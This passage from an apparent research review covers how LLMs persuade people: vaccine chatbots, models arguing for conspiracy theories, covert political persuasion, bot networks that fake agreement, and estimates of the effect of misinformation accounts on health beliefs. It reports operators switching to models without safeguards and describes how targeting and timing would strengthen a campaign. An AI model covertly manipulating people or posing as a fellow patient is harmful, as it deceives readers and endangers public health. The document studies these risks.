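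Immediately afterwards, parents in every group that received a message were more likely to say they would vaccinate their child. The effect was 0.48 standard deviations for the chatbot with its usual long replies, 0.33 for one limited to three sentences at a time, and 0.53 for the leaflets. After 45 days, the leaflets still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot had a detectable one. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who received no message.

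An anti-vaccine account could plausibly have a similar effect, one that is real at first but soon fades. The leaflets' success also suggests that the information matters more than talking to someone. The long-reply chatbot wrote about 820 words per parent and the short-reply one about 370, while the leaflets contained roughly 600 to 700. However, the comparison is imperfect because more parents dropped out during the chatbot conversations than while reading the leaflets. People can leave even more easily on social media, where nobody pays them to stay.

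*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in China that changed parents' behaviour. The trial gave parents in 90 school classes access to an LLM-based chatbot for two weeks and compared them with parents in 90 other classes, 2,671 parents in all. In the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these parents had only booked. Only 1.3% of parents in the chatbot group and 0.1% in the other group had daughters who had received the vaccine.

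The chatbot seems to have helped parents who were already willing to vaccinate take the next step. Almost three quarters of the parents had been willing from the start. Many asked the chatbot about prices, appointments and eligibility, and 49% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. Willingness to vaccinate barely differed between the groups, so the chatbot probably didn't work by persuading opponents.

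Health scams could benefit from the same kind of help. A viewer who already trusts one of the AI-generated doctors on Facebook needs just a link to buy the supplement, so a study that measured only beliefs would miss the purchase.

### AI arguments for false claims

The most direct trial evidence on harmful persuasion concerns conspiracy theories rather than vaccines. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

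| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly produced arguments against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Safeguards can therefore prevent this use, but an operator can choose a model without them, as the Clemson network's operators did when they switched to Dolphin.

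GPT-4o could mislead people even when told to be accurate, by selecting true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. The most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief in it. Allen's study found the same problem in news stories, but the chatbot could also choose facts to address one person's doubts.

Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims right after the conversation, and belief fell below its starting level. This is encouraging for fact-checkers who can reach misled people quickly, but a covert account provides no correction, and the people it misled may never see one. The participants had also picked theories they were unsure about, which probably made them easier to persuade than committed supporters or opponents of vaccines.

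The effect on what people would post was smaller. In the experiment with the four newest models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would publicly support a theory fell by about 24 percentage points when the model argued against it. When the model argued for it, the share rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and by less with Gemini. If people behave similarly on real platforms, someone partly convinced by an LLM may not post in support of the claim, which would limit how far it spreads from person to person.

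### Open persuasion and covert persuasion

LLMs can now persuade people in text better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, AI raised charitable donations by 21 pence out of a possible pound, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

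The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true.

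Most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later. Among the people who took part in a follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to political chatbots. Experiments like Hackenburg's guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to have the conversation. Two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) did the same, and found that LLMs were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

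For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

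The researchers calculated how each treatment would have changed a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved the vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The covert result has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or nearly 4 points. On a more sensitive scale based on three questions, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

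The chatbot had few chances to make covert arguments. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation prompts to create more opportunities. But this rarity explains only part of the difference in effect. Correcting for the people who received no covert argument doubled the effect to 0.068, which was still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they did not change their minds any more.

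Length and timing probably matter too. The covert arguments contained a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. For those with an opening in the final 24 hours, the effect after the same correction was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's. The researchers didn't assign this timing at random, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the fading that Sehgal and Hackenburg observed.

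Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes from a lack of evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues more cautiously that real influence may be harder to achieve. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question. The lack of evidence is a weak argument by itself, because investigators who expose an influence operation usually measure its reach, not its audience's beliefs. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is a better reason to expect small effects, at least from chatbots that slip in a political point.

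### From political chats to short health posts

A post in a feed resembles Velez's covert arguments more than Hackenburg's debates. The post is short, the reader didn't ask for it, and it appears among unrelated material. One more anti-vaccine post from a fake account posing as a mother will therefore probably have an effect closer to 1 point than to 21, and possibly much smaller than 1.

Replies are different because an LLM-operated account can answer someone who has just asked whether a vaccine is safe, and can keep answering. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the slowed-down AI persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did, even with messages of about 55 words, close to the length of an ordinary comment. But those conversations lasted about six turns, and few strangers stay in an argument on X for that long. The Zurich accounts operated in an unusually favourable setting,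 a forum devoted to changing minds.

The size of the effect may depend on the health question. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues. Childhood vaccination is such an issue for some people, but many health questions are closer to basic income. A parent who has never heard of a new vaccine, or a patient choosing between two unfamiliar treatments, has no settled opinion.

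It is also unclear how the results would change if the speaker had a different identity. Velez's participants knew they were using a chatbot in a study, and those who received the covert arguments rated it as slightly more biased than the others did. A persona that claims to have the reader's disease might seem more trustworthy than any chatbot. Hackenburg's persuaders were strangers to their audience, and the researchers note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. None of these trials tested a relationship like one an account could build over months in a patients' forum.

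### False agreement

A network of accounts can also make an opinion look popular, which a single chatbot can't do. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, actors all gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and many real participants went along with them at least once. A parent who sees twenty other parents refuse a vaccine might conclude that refusing is normal.

Asch's participants had to answer aloud in front of the group, so the size of his effect is a poor guide to conformity on social media. They may also have agreed in public while still privately believing what they saw. Similarly, in a health misinformation campaign, a parent who stops defending a vaccine online but still has their child vaccinated has been silenced rather than persuaded. That silence may still make refusal look more popular to other readers.

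False agreement is much easier to create in a small group. If three of ten people in a discussion oppose a vaccine, eight fake accounts would turn a 30% minority into a 61% majority. In a conversation among 100,000 people with the same initial split, an operator would need more than 40,000 accounts to create a majority. Official consultations are vulnerable too, because fake responses like those in the UK vaping case can reverse the apparent result without changing anyone's mind.

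To measure the effect of false agreement, an experiment has to separate the number of accounts from the number of arguments. Twenty posts usually contain more arguments than one post, and Hackenburg's results suggest that more claims are more persuasive, whoever makes them. Researchers could show all participants the same six arguments about an invented treatment, but attribute them to one account for half of the participants and to six accounts for the rest. Any difference between the two groups would come from the apparent agreement. Researchers could also ask participants what they privately believe and what they would be willing to post, since Costello's results show that one can change without the other.

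Simulations in which LLM agents influence each other's beliefs, like those in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, measure how models respond to apparent agreement. People may respond differently, so these simulations can't replace experiments on people's health beliefs.

### From exposure to effect

The average effect of automated accounts on a population depends on how much the misinformation changes people who see it ($e$), the share of people who see it ($x$), and the share of that exposure that comes from bots ($b$):

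$$\text{average effect}=e\times x\times b$$

Suppose that a false claim lowers the intention to vaccinate by 2 percentage points among those who see it, that 10% of people see it, and that bots account for 5% of the exposure. The average effect of the bots is then

$$2\times 0.10\times 0.05=0.01\ \text{percentage points}$$

In a country of 10 million adults, about 1,000 people would no longer intend to get vaccinated. These numbers are illustrative, but the assumed bot share of 5% is not obviously too low. In Dunn's study, bots accounted for 0.5% of vaccine exposures among users at the 75th percentile, and using that share would cut the estimate to 100 people.

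The formula assumes that the effect is proportional to exposure and that the people bots reach are as easy to persuade as everyone else. If only half of the exposed people can be persuaded, by 4 points each, and the bots reach only that half, the average effect doubles to 0.02 points. If the bots mostly reach people who have already decided against the vaccine, the effect could be close to zero. The second possibility is realistic, because users in Dunn's sample whose feeds were mostly vaccine-critical were about four times as likely as the average user to have retweeted a bot.

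The estimate changes much more when an operator concentrates on a small group or starts conversations. The table compares the first calculation with two others.

| Scenario | Effect on those exposed | Share exposed | Exposure due to bots | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts seen across a country | 2 points | 10% | 5% | 0.01 points |
| Posts in one parents' forum | 2 points | 80% | 60% | 0.96 points |
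| Long conversations across a country | 10 points | 0.5% | 100% | 0.05 points |

If the forum has 10,000 members, about 96 parents would no longer intend to vaccinate. Averaged over 10 million adults, that is a drop of 0.001 percentage points, which a national survey could not detect. But if many of those parents live in the same town, one school there could have enough unvaccinated children for measles to spread.

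The 50,000 conversations would change the intentions of about 5,000 people, five times as many as the posts would across the country. At 14 minutes each, the median in Hackenburg's policy experiments, they would take human staff about 11,700 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. An LLM removes most of that labour, which is the main reason to expect LLM-operated accounts to matter more than older bots. The operator would still have to find 50,000 people willing to talk for that long, and each conversation would give the platform a chance to notice the operation.

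All of these estimates shrink as the effect fades. If people kept only 14% of the initial change, as they did with AI in Hackenburg's follow-up, the 5,000 would fall to about 700 within months. Timing could therefore matter more than the number of people reached. A campaign that peaks in the week of a school vaccination day could affect parents' decisions before its influence fades, and parents who miss the appointment may not make another one even after they stop worrying.

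In principle, $b$ should also include the extra views that real people's posts gain from bots' likes and shares. A campaign that showed a story like the *Chicago Tribune*'s to an extra million people could have a larger effect than one that wrote a million posts of its own.

### The missing study

None of the studies above links identified LLM-operated accounts to measured changes in health beliefs. The persuasion trials measured opinions but used chatbots that the researchers controlled. The investigations of real networks identified accounts but didn't survey the people who saw them. Allen's study connected exposure to intentions without identifying automated accounts. Users awarded the Zurich accounts more than 100 deltas, but a delta is a public concession in a debate, not a before-and-after measure of belief.

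To close this gap, a study would have to combine an AI company's records and a platform's exposure logs with surveys of users' health beliefs before and after they saw the posts. It would also need a fair comparison group. The platform chose what to show users partly based on their interests, so those who saw the posts will differ from those who didn't. Comparing the two groups directly would have the same problem as comparing counties.

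A platform that had to take down a large network of accounts in stages could use the removals to study how a misinformation campaign affects health beliefs. It could remove groups of accounts in random order and survey the users each group had reached. Users reached by the groups removed first would have slightly less exposure than the others. Deliberately exposing more people to the campaign would be unethical, but this design would not show any user more misinformation than they would otherwise have seen. The platform would still have to justify any delay, and it should remove a claim that was causing immediate harm at once.

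Such a study would have to concentrate on people who had seen a lot of the network's posts. Suppose that 70% of people intend to get vaccinated and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of statistical significance. The number of people needed in each of two groups is about

$$n=\frac{2\times 0.7\times 0.3\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the groups as a proportion. To detect a national effect of 0.01 points, each group would need about 330 million people. If the researchers surveyed only people who had seen the claim, the bots' effect would be 0.1 points and each group would need 3.3 million. If they could find people who had seen the claim only from the identified accounts, the effect would be 2 points and about 8,200 people per group would be enough. Measuring beliefs beforehand would reduce these numbers further.

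To survey people exposed to LLM-operated accounts, researchers would need the platform's exposure logs, a confirmed list of those accounts, and the users' consent. They would also have to start before the platform removes the accounts, because people who learn that a supposed fellow patient was a machine may then describe their earlier beliefs differently.
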